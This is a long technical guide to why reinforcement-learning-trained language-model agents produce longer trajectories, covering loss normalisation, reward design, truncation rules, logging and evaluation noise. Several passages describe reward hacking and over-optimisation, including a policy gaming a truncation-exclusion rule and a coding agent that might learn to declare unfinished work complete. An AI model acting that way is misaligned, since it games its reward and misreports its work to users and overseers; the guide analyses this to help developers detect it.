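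For an agent, the relevant length is usually the number of tokens the model wrote, because the mask removes tool output before the averaging. A failed trajectory therefore receives a smaller penalty per token if the model deliberated for 20,000 tokens, but not if a tool printed a huge log. If this bias is present, failures should lengthen more than successes, even after reward has flattened.

### Negative rewards in PPO

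*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related argument about PPO: when the final reward is negative, PPO favours longer responses, and when it is positive, shorter ones. People often describe this as an effect of discounting, but the discount factor γ is usually 1 in language-model training. The argument depends on a second parameter, λ, which appears in the usual way of estimating advantages:

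Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Each δ is the critic's prediction error, which equals the reward plus the critic's next prediction minus its previous one. When λ is below 1, an error counts less for tokens further before it. λ is commonly set to 0.95.

In the simplest case, the critic predicts zero everywhere and a failed attempt gets −1 at the end. The last token has an advantage of −1, the one before it −0.95, and the token 100 places before the last about −0.006. The advantages add up to about −20 however long the attempt is, so their average is −0.02 over 1,000 tokens and −0.002 over 10,000. The loss is the negative of this average, so the longer failure has the lower loss. If the attempt succeeds and gets +1, the signs reverse and the shorter response has the lower loss.

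The argument depends on several assumptions, and each can fail. One is that the loss is averaged over the tokens of a response. If the code sums the per-token losses instead, every long failure contributes the same −20 and the preference for length disappears. A lower loss also doesn't in itself push the policy towards longer responses, because training treats the advantages as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. Length affects the policy through the smaller weight on each token of a long failure, much as in GRPO.

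Once the critic has learned something, the incentive to lengthen trajectories depends on the difference between the reward and the critic's prediction, not on the reward's sign alone. If a failure scores −1 and the critic predicts −0.9 throughout a task that nearly always fails, the difference is only −0.1 and the effect shrinks to a tenth. If a failure scores 0 and the critic predicts 0.4, the difference is −0.4, so scoring failures 0 instead of −1 doesn't remove the incentive.

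The argument fails when γ = λ = 1, because the advantage then reduces to R − V(sₜ), as in Yang and colleagues' setup. If the critic predicts zero, every token of a failed attempt has an advantage of −1, so the average is also −1, regardless of the attempt's length. Growing responses in such a run need a different cause. It could still be the division by response length, which spreads the −1 over more tokens whatever λ is.

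*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* concludes that minimising the loss is the main reason responses get longer. As evidence, it reports that the loss was positive in experiments where rewards were consistently negative, and negative in those where rewards were mostly positive. These signs match the theory, but they are weaker evidence than showing that length stops growing when λ is set to 1.

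*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) used PPO with the settings in question, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, and long reasoning appeared in only some configurations until the researchers added a reward for length. They point to the KL penalty, which applies to every token and so penalises long responses more. Other terms can therefore outweigh any effect the PPO loss has on length. The theory predicts that length should grow while most attempts fail and shrink once most succeed. A developer can check this by separating tasks by success rate.

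### Extra turns that cost nothing

Agents have a further reason to continue because they can try something, see the result and try again. A model answering a question in one message has this reason only in a weaker form. Yang and colleagues' reward is P/20, where P is the number of passing checks. If the reward doesn't penalise extra turns, a turn with probability p of passing one more check adds p/20 to the expected reward. This is 0.0025 at p = 0.05 and still positive at p = 0.001. An agent with one check left and a 5% chance per turn has a 64% chance of passing it within 20 turns. If each turn takes 500 tokens, the agent uses up to 10,000 tokens for an expected gain of 0.032 in reward.

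Further edits can also break checks that already pass. With probability q of breaking m of them, the expected change from one turn is

(p − qm) / 20

With p = 0.05 and a 2% chance of breaking one check, the turn is still worth taking because its expected value is +0.0015. If the same accident would break three checks, the value is −0.0005 and the agent should stop. An agent can reduce q, the chance of an accident, by saving a copy of the files, running its own tests after each edit and restoring the copy when something breaks. These precautions are good practice, but they take extra turns and make it worthwhile to continue for longer.

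The agent usually can't see the verifier's checks, so it can't tell when P has reached its maximum. As long as it assigns some probability to having missed a requirement, checking again has positive expected value. Training can produce this behaviour without the model learning to do the calculation. If trajectories that kept working passed slightly more checks than the critic or the group average predicted, the update makes their tokens more likely, including the ones that continued the work instead of ending it.

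Pass-or-fail rewards create the same incentive, but in fewer situations. For example, an agent that has passed three of five checks and has no chance of passing all five gains 0.05 from passing a fourth under P/20, but nothing under pass-or-fail. Pass-or-fail also discourages unnecessary edits to a finished solution more strongly. With five checks, an edit that has a 2% chance of breaking one check lowers the expected reward by 2% under pass-or-fail, but by only 0.4% under P/20 (0.001 out of a maximum of 0.25).

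This argument assumes that extra turns carry no penalty, but a limit can introduce one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO, with no length term in the reward, and compared three reward designs with three random seeds each. One design gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. The other two gave partial credit for overlapping words, and one of these also gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

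Trajectories got shorter with partial credit and no penalty for searching, although both might be expected to lengthen them. In the longest run with word-overlap credit alone, tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per trajectory and tokens from 6,435 to 3,694, while average held-out accuracy rose from 9.2% to 35.2%. With exact-match reward and the same seed, trajectories first shortened, then grew back to 6.2 calls and 6,031 tokens. The final truncation rate was about 1% under both partial-credit rewards, and 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% for the three exact-match seeds.

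Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the cap of 8,192 tokens acted as a hidden penalty, because an agent that reached it had given no answer and scored 0. Under partial credit, a finished answer usually scored above 0, so an agent that hit the cap lost those points. Under exact match, it had less to lose because a finished wrong answer also scored 0. Consistent with this explanation, the truncation rate and the share of attempts without a valid answer had a correlation of at least 0.98 in every run. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the model may already have leaned towards concise tool use.

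The cap can affect a terminal agent very differently, because the agent's work stays on the disk. If the tests run on the container as the agent left it at the cut-off, the checks it has passed still count, so it has an incentive to continue right up to the limit. Turn counts would then probably grow most on partly solved tasks with several checks, and many late edits would change P by one or not at all.

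### Tasks that need longer attempts

Developers wanted some of this growth. If a hard task takes 30 commands to solve and the policy has been stopping after 15, the attempts that continue will succeed more often, earn positive advantages and become more common, so length rises. Length seems to have had the same real connection with success on Shen and colleagues' nginx task.

Responses can get longer because the training tasks require more reasoning, and comparing runs on different tasks shows this more clearly than a single run can. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GSPO on questions about charts, diagrams and science, and its responses got shorter. When they added mathematics problems that require more complex reasoning, responses got longer. Both runs used the same algorithm, so the difference came from the data. The experiment doesn't show that every extra token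 helped with the harder problems.

More visible effort does not always make a model more accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for producing longer and more self-reflective responses as reinforcement learning progressed. It wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" more often than its base model, but responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Jayadas and colleagues' agents became much better while doing fewer searches than at the start, but in seven of the nine runs the checkpoints that searched more also tended to score higher.

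Training can reinforce useless steps along with useful ones. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a trajectory, so if long attempts succeed because they contain a necessary test, training also reinforces the repeated file listings around it. An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows how far a shortcut can spread in this way. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded only correct answers, and put a suggested answer in each prompt. Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. For the same reason, a model could keep producing long trajectories after the extra length stops helping, although the experiment tested hints, not length.

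If the growth in trajectory length is useful, held-out scores should rise with it, the longer attempts should be mostly on harder tasks, and a tighter budget should stop the policy from solving some of the tasks it has newly learned to solve. An agent may also take more turns only because compaction has removed information it already had, and this can happen on hard tasks too.

### Which causes can act together

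The training setup rules out some causes of longer trajectories. A terminal agent trained with GRPO and scored by tests has no critic, so the PPO argument does not apply, and it has no learned grader that could favour long prose. Its trajectories can still grow because the loss is divided by response length, because extra turns carry no penalty under partial credit, or because the tasks require more steps. The same three causes are possible with PPO at γ = λ = 1, but the first applies only if the code averages the loss within each response. Adding a judge model for code quality would make a learned grader's preferences a possible cause again.

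The remaining causes can reinforce one another within a single trajectory. Suppose an agent has passed three of five checks and keeps trying for a fourth. If it succeeds, the reward favours the extra turns. If it fails, it still keeps credit for the three checks. Even if its advantage is negative, dividing by length spreads the penalty over more tokens, so each token is penalised less.

The mix of causes can also change during a run. Early on, trajectories may get longer because the policy is learning to finish harder tasks. Once those gains run out, the loss or the lack of a penalty on extra turns can still push length up while held-out scores stay flat. Liu, Chen and colleagues' two curves look like this. Length grew under both losses at first, but it kept growing only under GRPO after reward growth slowed.

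Causes that lengthen and shorten responses can also offset each other. GSPO shortened responses in Liu, Yin and colleagues' first experiment, but responses grew longer in Weng and colleagues' runs with the same method, perhaps because the quality reward increased length more than GSPO reduced it. This is only a plausible explanation, since the models and tasks also differed. Similarly, overall length could stay flat while wasted turns increase on some tasks and the model solves others faster.

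## What to record during a run

A batch average can stay flat while some trajectories waste more turns and others finish sooner, so the developer needs one record per trajectory. The training code can calculate any average from these records. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the logging guide for a commercial training service, describes a file in which each line covers one trajectory and lists the model's input length, output length and reward at every step. The developer can use this file later to check whether only the failures got longer, without repeating the run.

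### The minimum log

| Quantity | How to count it | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written tokens per turn | Tokens the policy generated, divided by turns | Separates longer messages from more messages |
| Turns | Model messages, including invalid tool calls | Shows whether the agent interacts more |
| Total tokens | Everything in the context, including tool output | Determines when an attempt reaches the context limit |
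| Truncation rate | A separate rate for context, output, turn and time limits | Reveals growth that the limits cut off |
| Raw training reward | The verifier's score before bonuses, penalties or normalisation | Shows whether the policy earns more on the task itself |
| Held-out score | Fixed tasks, grader and budget | The best available measure of real performance |
| Score per token | The held-out score beside the tokens spent on it | Shows what a gain costs |

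Mean response length is roughly the number of turns multiplied by the tokens per turn, so recording both shows which is driving a change in length. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent whose mean response length grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. Turns rose by 78%, from 46.6 to 83.1, and tokens per turn by only 17%, from about 933 to 1,093. A developer seeing this pattern should look first for a cause that adds turns, such as more checking or retries that carry no penalty.

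"Total tokens" needs a fixed definition, because an agent rereads its history at every turn. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to repair software. Late in training, its GRPO agent wrote an average of 17,800 tokens per attempt. One evaluation attempt, in a different harness, processed about 1.96 million tokens. Most of that gap comes from rereading, since 60 model calls with an average of 30,000 tokens in context already add up to 1.8 million. The number of tokens processed is the better measure of compute used. If the harness uses compaction, the final context can be short even after a very long attempt, so the log should also count compactions.

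A single truncation rate is easy to misread. Liufu and colleagues count a trajectory as truncated only when its total tokens reach the budget, so their rate leaves out attempts that stopped at the cap of 100 interactions. Du and colleagues record why each attempt ended. Among the attempts they excluded from training, timeouts were the most common reason under the Claude Code harness, while failed environment set-ups were the most common under OpenCode, even though the model and sandbox system were the same.

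Reward should be logged before any shaping, meaning bonuses or penalties added to the task score. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent on a judge's score for its answer, with adjustments of 0.10 for behaviours such as repeating a search. An agent that stops repeating searches can gain 0.10 without answering any more questions correctly. Tai and colleagues therefore use the judge's raw score to decide whether learning has plateaued. Logging reward after GRPO's normalisation would be even worse, because advantages average zero within every group and the curve would be flat whatever the policy did.

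Score per token shows whether a gain came from using more tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Liufu and colleagues' starting model solved 27.9% of tasks with an estimated 2.36 million tokens per task. After GRPO training, it solved 38.9% with 1.96 million, so the score per million tokens rose from 11.8 to 19.8 points. But the ratio is also higher for an agent that solves the easy tasks and gives up quickly on the rest, and it falls whenever an agent gets more attempts. Liufu and colleagues also trained an agent to retry after seeing why its patch had failed the tests. Its first attempt scored 41.7% with 1.89 million tokens, the second added 11.1 points with 1.26 million, and the eleventh added 0.4 points with 0.64 million. The log should therefore record score and tokens separately, so that a developer can calculate how much the score rose for a given increase in tokens.

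### Why averages mislead

Suppose 90 trajectories have 16,000 tokens each and another ten have 36,000 each, so the mean is 18,000. If the ten longest double in length and nothing else changes, the mean rises by 20%, to 21,600. It would rise by the same amount if every trajectory became 20% longer.

| Tokens per trajectory | Before | Longest tenth doubles | All grow by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18,000 | 21,600 | 21,600 |
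| Median | 16,000 | 16,000 | 19,200 |
| 95th percentile | 36,000 | 72,000 | 43,200 |

If only ten trajectories are long, a developer can read them and may find one repeated failure. A different response is needed if the policy has changed its behaviour everywhere.

Real agent runs have this skewed shape. *Heddle* (2026), a scheduling system for agent training, profiled one run in which the slowest trajectory took more than four times as long as the median. Across 3,699 of Du and colleagues' training attempts, the median duration was 770 seconds, the mean 920 and the 99th percentile 3,189. Logging the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles would show changes in the tail that the mean obscures.

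The solve rate also affects average length. Suppose solved attempts average 12,000 tokens and failed ones 24,000. If the solve rate rises from 40% to 60%, the overall mean falls from 19,200 to 16,800, although neither kind of attempt got shorter. *My FAULT* (2026), which trained agents with a limit of 30 steps, notes that a lower mean in its own curves can reflect shorter successes, or successes replacing failures that ran to the limit. Failed attempts are often longer than successful ones. In Tai and colleagues' run, incorrect trajectories used more tool calls than correct ones at every plotted step.

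Length is worth plotting separately for solved, failed and truncated attempts. The record should store the outcome and the reason for stopping in separate fields, because an agent working in a terminal can reach a limit after it has fixed the program.

Splitting results by difficulty requires task groups that stay the same throughout the run, such as groups based on how often the starting policy solved each task. If the developer regroups tasks by current success rate, newly solved tasks leave the "hard" group, which makes the group's responses look longer and less successful even if no task got worse.

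Mean reward can also rise while the agent gets worse at some tasks. Between the first and last epochs that Du and colleagues sampled in their Claude Code run, the observed solve rate rose on 1,135 tasks and fell on 471. Some of these changes are chance, since they estimated each rate from eight attempts and the median fall was 0.125, or one fewer success. A decline on one task deserves attention when it persists across several epochs or when many similar tasks decline with it.

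### How a limit hides growth

When a trajectory reaches the context limit, the log records the limit instead of the length the trajectory would have had, which statisticians call censoring. As more trajectories reach the limit, average length flattens even if the policy would write more without the limit.

For example, a policy might produce five equally common kinds of attempt that would use 8,000, 12,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 tokens, under a limit of 32,000. The table shows what happens as these untruncated lengths grow to 1.5, 2 and 3 times their original values.

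| Growth in preferred length | Mean without a limit | Recorded mean | Mean of finished attempts | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 24,000 | 22,900 | 20,600 | 20% |
| 2 times | 32,000 | 26,800 | 23,300 | 40% |
| 3 times | 48,000 | 30,400 | 24,000 | 80% |

Between the last two rows, the preferred length grows by 50% and the truncation rate doubles, but the recorded mean grows by only 13%. The mean of finished attempts grows by only 3%, because it leaves out the attempts that grew most. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists both means and the truncation rate as standard metrics. The median remains accurate as long as fewer than half of the attempts reach the limit, but the 90th percentile stops being informative once more than a tenth do.

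The length of the model's own writing may not show the change either, because tool output also fills the context. Over ten late training steps, Liufu and colleagues' two agents took similar numbers of turns (62.0 and 60.4) and wrote similar numbers of tokens (16,200 and 17,800), but their truncation rates were 5.2% and 10.5%. The first agent's averages include second attempts, so the two groups aren't directly comparable, but a plot of written tokens alone would have shown little difference between them.

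Where average length settles also depends on how training treats truncated responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trained coding models and found that leaving more truncated responses out of the update made length grow faster and settle closer to the maximum.

AReaL's *Diagnosing RL Performance*, a guide to an open-source training framework, recommends acting when more than 5% of trajectories end without a stop token, the token a model uses to mark the end of its output. It suggests raising the token limit or filtering out overly long trajectories. It also advises watching this rate closely whenever average length climbs steadily. The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb, not an experimental finding. Both of Liufu and colleagues' agents exceeded it but still solved many more tasks than the starting model.

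For agents, counting missing stop tokens can also understate truncation. An agent that reaches its turn cap may have ended its last message normally, so this metric would count the attempt as finished. If the developer chooses AReaL's second remedy, filtering, the logged rate may fall without any change in the policy, so the count should come before the filter.

Whether the truncation rate is rising or falling is usually more informative than its level. In a GRPO run in *AgentMercury* (2026), which trains agents on business tasks, about 35% of responses were truncated at the start and almost none by the end, while raw reward rose from about 0.4 to between 0.55 and 0.60. Response length rose until the middle of the run and then fell. An alarm set at 5% truncation would have gone off at the start of this run, even though the run was improving.

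A falling truncation rate is ambiguous. *PAEC* (2026) trained reasoning models with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. About a tenth of responses reached the limit at first, but very few did later. The paper takes this as evidence that uncontrolled growth in length did not drive the gains, but it also acknowledges that the limit may have selected against long responses. The policy had learned to stay within the limit, but this does not show what it would do with a larger one.

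### Attempts missing from the log

Some long attempts never reach the log. Yang and colleagues, for example, drop slow attempts from each batch. In one step they measured, the scheduler cancelled 48 of 561 attempts (8.6%), while the counter of completed attempts showed a full batch. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task.

Suppose 10 of the remaining 513 trajectories in that step had been truncated. A log of completed attempts would show a truncation rate of 2%, but with the 48 cancelled attempts included, 58 of 561, or 10%, would have stopped before the agent was done. If the policy then became slower on hard tasks, more of those attempts would be cancelled and the logged average might barely change. The optimiser would also learn less from the tasks where partial credit was supposed to help.

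Discarding old data can have a similar effect. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating while attempts are in progress, so a long attempt may finish several versions behind the current policy. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, warn that filtering by age alone tends to remove harder problems, which take longer. Training reward can then rise partly because the remaining data is easier.

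A run's log should include the number of trajectories excluded from the update, even when there is a good reason to exclude them. Du and colleagues leave out infrastructure failures, which removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of trajectories depending on the harness. Under Claude Code, most of these failures were timeouts. If some timeouts happened because the agent was slow, rather than the machine, the exclusion also removed long attempts.

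The log should record how many trajectories the system launched and how many of those it completed, truncated, cancelled, filtered out and used for training. It should also record average reward separately for all training attempts and for those that the optimiser used, as AReaL does. A growing gap between the two averages means that the filter is having more effect. Thinking Machines also reports the tokens in discarded groups separately.

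### Instability after tool calls

Averages can also hide problems in the update itself. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) tracks each token's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a reference policy. A log-ratio of 0 means no change, and 1 means the token has become 2.7 times as likely. The paper plots the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio, separately for text before and after tool calls.

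After tool calls, this percentile grew steadily during training, while in text-only contexts it stayed level or fell. Loss, reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices are) looked stable over the same period. Microsoft's explanation is that tool output puts the model in situations the reference policy rarely encountered, where small changes to the policy can produce very large ratios. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

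The evidence is thin. Microsoft first noticed the pattern in production, but the published reproduction used one open-weight model in short experiments, described as "intentionally small-scale" and designed for clear diagnosis rather than statistical power. The pattern is also a sign of instability rather than over-optimisation, which can happen even when updates are smooth. The percentile is still worth logging if the training code already calculates the ratios, because it helps distinguish an optimiser problem from a reward problem when the held-out score falls.

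### How often to evaluate, and how much noise to expect

Yang and colleagues evaluated on held-out tasks every ten steps, which is reasonable for a run of about 100 steps. With three attempts at each task, one evaluation takes 267 trajectories, about 5% of the 5,120 they train on in ten steps. Longer runs can use wider intervals, with an extra evaluation whenever response length or truncation starts to rise.

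In an 89-task evaluation, each task is worth 1.1 percentage points, and repeated runs of the same evaluation often differ by several tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from running coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For a given agent and settings, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points.

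A standard approximation gives the number of runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference in scores. With σ = 1.5, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. A power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) arrives at the same numbers.

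Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If the tasks vary in the same way, going from 500 tasks to 89 raises the standard deviation of the score from 1.5 to about 3.6 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 50 single-attempt runs. Three attempts per task reduce the standard deviation to about 2.1 points, but two checkpoints would still have to differ by nearly 6 points for the difference to clearly exceed the noise. This is broadly consistent with measurements in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), where two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks.

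A single flat or falling point is therefore weak evidence of over-optimisation. Averaging five neighbouring evaluations would reduce the standard deviation from 2.1 to about 0.9 if true performance changes slowly over that stretch. Picking the highest point tends to overstate performance. If eleven checkpoints were equally good, the best of their eleven scores would be about 3 points too high on average, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh evaluation. It also needs fresh tasks if the old ones influenced the choice. Liufu and colleagues, for instance, selected their checkpoint partly on 100 of the 500 tasks they then used to report its score.

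The evaluation budget also has to stay fixed. Tai and colleagues report 42.3% on one benchmark with a limit of 75 turns, and 35.7% in their formal evaluation with a limit of 50. If a developer raised the limit during a run, the evaluation curve could jump even if the policy had not improved.

Infrastructure failures can lower the validation score even when the policy has not got worse. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because of a problem with task set-up, and only 60 of 172 trajectories had reached the verifier. Smaller failures can also distort scores. When Du and colleagues compared four training sets, they first scored lost validation attempts as zero. Counting only the tasks that had run changed the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points and narrowed the spread across four evaluations of the same starting checkpoint from 2.4 to 0.8 points.

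## How to score a trajectory that hits the limit

In the first example of the Java task, the attempt that ran out of context before writing a report got a reward of zero. That seems fair, because it left nothing that would pass a test. But another attempt might fix both bugs and then reach the limit while rereading its report. The training code needs a rule for handling truncated trajectories like these, and that rule affects what the policy learns as much as the rest of the reward does.

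The developer can score a truncated attempt as a failure, leave it out of the update, lower the reward gradually as an attempt nears the limit, give partial credit if the attempt solved the task, or let the agent continue with a shortened history. The developer has more options with agents than with single-message reasoning because the verifier can test the files an unfinished attempt leaves behind, whereas an unfinished answer to a mathematics problem usually contains nothing to grade.

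### One group under four rules

Suppose the policy attempts a task eight times with a pass-or-fail reward. Four attempts finish correctly, two finish with a wrong solution, and two reach the limit. One of the truncated attempts had already solved the task. The table shows the GRPO advantages under each rule.

| Rule for truncated attempts | Finished, correct (4) | Finished, wrong (2) | Truncated, solved (1) | Truncated, unsolved (1) |
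|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score both zero | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove both before computing advantages | +0.71 | −1.41 | no update | no update |
| Compute advantages, then remove both | +1 | −1 | no update | no update |
| Give 0.5 for a solved task | +0.94 | −1.21 | −0.13 | −1.21 |

If a trajectory that solved the task but hit the limit scores zero, the same as a wrong solution, the policy learns to finish within the limit. But it also learns to avoid every step of that trajectory as strongly as it learns to avoid the steps of a wrong solution.

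If the code removes both truncated attempts before computing the advantages, the baseline comes from the other six, whose mean reward is 0.67. A wrong solution then gets an advantage of −1.41, while running over the limit carries no penalty. The policy therefore does better by continuing past the limit than by submitting a solution that may well be wrong. Removing the attempts after computing the advantages reduces the penalty for a wrong solution, but running over the limit still carries none.

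Partial credit ranks finishing above solving the task without finishing, and both above failing, which is probably the order a developer would choose. The solved but unfinished attempt gets a reward of 0.5, close to the group's mean of 0.56, so training does little to encourage or discourage it.

### The case for leaving truncated attempts out

Yu and colleagues point out in *DAPO* that a penalty for truncation can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which adds noise to the reward. When they masked the loss on truncated responses, a rule they call overlong filtering, training became more stable, and their 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 30 to 36.

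*Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks any trajectory that exceeds the turn or length limit, or ends without an answer, because such trajectories made training unstable.

A cap affects some tasks much more than others. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a limit of 8,192 tokens would have cut off more than 75% of responses to AIME problems but only 15% of responses to the easier MATH500 problems. Scoring truncated attempts as zero would therefore wrongly penalise reasoning mostly on the hardest problems.

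### How exclusion can feed on itself

Excluding attempts that hit the limit does not discourage the model from producing them. If something else in training favours longer attempts, such as extra turns that carry no penalty, more attempts will hit the limit and the code will exclude more of them.

Excluding truncated attempts also shifts the remaining data toward short tasks, so the policy gets less practice on the long tasks it needs to learn to finish. Suppose half of the tasks are short, with 5% of attempts truncated, and half are long, with 40% truncated. After exclusion, the long tasks make up 39% of the training data instead of 50%. If attempts then lengthen until the truncation rates are 10% and 70%, the long tasks make up only 25%.

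*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) has the clearest test of this. For each prompt, the average pass-or-fail reward is a product:

average reward = share of attempts that finish × accuracy of the finished attempts

In the group of eight, scoring truncated attempts zero gives a mean score of 0.5, which is the share of attempts that finished (0.75) times the accuracy of those attempts (0.67). Training can raise either factor. If the code removes truncated attempts before computing the advantages, only the accuracy of finished attempts counts. If the two wrong attempts had hit the limit instead of finishing, that accuracy would have risen from 67% to 100%, although the policy would still have solved only four of the eight tasks.

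The Skywork researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with an 8K limit and compared keeping truncated responses, removing them before computing advantages, and removing them afterwards. When they removed them before, the accuracy of finished responses rose throughout training, but the truncation rate also rose and overall accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking. Removing them afterwards gave results between those of the other two rules. When evaluated with a 32K limit, which few responses reach, all three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so exclusion had not made the model better at reasoning. The researchers also suggest that exclusion left fewer useful examples in each batch, which may explain part of the result.

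They therefore scored truncated responses as failures. At the start of their main 7-billion-parameter run, about 40% of responses were truncated. Over the first 100 steps, reward rose even though the accuracy of finished responses dropped sharply, because the policy learned to finish more of its responses. A developer who sees training reward rise while the truncation rate falls should calculate the share of responses that finish and the accuracy of those that do before concluding that the policy solves problems better.

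Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *rStar2-Agent*, where an agent solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Overlong filtering brought no benefit and raised the share of attempts that ran over the limit. They suspect that many of these attempts were repetitive and that the policy received no signal to stop. When they kept truncated attempts as failures, spikes in the truncation rate subsided on their own within a few steps.

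In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues against excluding rollouts in general. Users of the finished model get every kind of output, including the kinds the training code removed, so exclusion trains the policy on a different distribution from the one it will face. Kalomaze calls masking "the absence of pressure". According to documentation for the training library verl, which the post cites, most of the experiments in *DAPO*, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering. The filter's six-point gain was over a plain GRPO baseline, so it doesn't show that the filter helps when a recipe already has another way to control length.

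The blogger kalomaze cites Hugging Face's Open-R1 project as a warning. Its team called overlong filtering essential for stability, then found that evaluation scores fell as rewards rose, a sign of over-optimisation. The team blamed a small batch size and reported that a larger one solved the problem. The blogger doubts this explanation but concedes that there are too many other differences to prove that the filtering was responsible.

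### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the truncated attempts contain. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, tested overlong filtering on 8-billion-parameter models at different token limits. The filter helped substantially at 8K but much less at 20K. Many of the responses cut off at 8K were still making progress, whereas those cut off at 20K were more often repetitive or failing to end. Training with the filter also produced longer responses than training without it at 20K, but not at 8K.

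This doesn't reconcile all the results. Yu and colleagues gained six points from filtering with a 20,480-token limit, while Shang and colleagues gained nothing with a shorter limit. The results also conflict on repetition. *Part I* reports that filtering reduced the share of truncated responses that were stuck in a loop, the opposite of what Shang and colleagues suspected. The models and tasks differed, and only one of the three projects trained an agent with tools.

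*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* tries a compromise for models that write code. It excludes only a random share of the truncated responses whose answer is correct or incomplete and whose last 128 tokens don't repeat the 128 before them. With full exclusion, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, while the selective rule was more stable and ended higher. But excluding just 30% of the qualifying responses made length grow about as fast as excluding all of them, so a developer using this rule still has to watch length.

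It is easier to justify excluding attempts that ended because a sandbox crashed, since the policy did not cause the crash and has nothing to learn from it.

### What scoring truncation as failure teaches

If truncated attempts score zero, the policy learns whatever earns the most reward within the training limit. Suppose a quick approach solves a task 40% of the time and always finishes. A thorough approach would solve it 80% of the time if every attempt finished, but only 45% do. If finishing doesn't depend on whether the solution is right, the thorough approach scores 36% and training favours the quick one. With twice the limit, the thorough approach might do much better.

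This is the right lesson only if users will run the agent under the same limit. Over a long training run, the policy may learn to give up on approaches that would have worked under a larger limit, such as the one Tang, Tao and colleagues used in their evaluation.

The damage from a hard length cap seems to depend on the task and the algorithm. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, such a cap made models more efficient on average, but accuracy fell more on the harder benchmarks. More than 45% of responses were truncated at the start of training, and more than 10% still were after 200 steps.

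*DLER* (2025) traces some of the lost accuracy to GRPO's normalisation. Truncation makes rewards within a group vary more, and dividing by each group's standard deviation then biases the advantages. With the whole batch's standard deviation instead, a 7-billion-parameter model still wrote shorter responses but recovered accuracy it had lost under GRPO. A drop in held-out scores after tightening a limit therefore doesn't prove that the tasks need more tokens.

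In the Skywork experiments, scoring truncated responses as failures did little harm. Training under the 8K limit cut the average response length, measured with a 32K limit, from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens, while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed about the same. The starting model had apparently been using many unnecessary tokens.

### Penalising length gradually

A hard cap treats an attempt that finishes one token before the limit as a complete success and one that needed another token as a complete failure. The second rule in *DAPO*, soft overlong punishment, makes this transition gradual. The recipe aims for responses of up to 16,384 tokens and allows another 4,096 before it cuts them off. Within that extra space, the reward falls by

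(length − 16,384) / 4,096

Combined with the recipe's correctness reward of 1 or −1, this gives the following totals:

| Response length | Correct answer | Wrong or missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens (the limit) | 0 | −2 |

With the length penalty, a policy can learn from small differences in length before its responses reach the limit. When Yu and colleagues added the penalty, the AIME score rose from 38 to 41. They added it on top of earlier techniques, so the three-point gain measures its effect in that combination and may not carry over to others.

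The penalty also makes running out of tokens worse than being wrong. A wrong guess at 17,000 tokens scores −1.15, compared with −2 at the limit, so near the limit even a hopeless guess scores better than running out. That does little harm in a mathematics problem, where the result is a wrong answer. A coding agent trained this way might learn to declare unfinished work complete, which a user may find harder to notice than an attempt that was visibly cut off.

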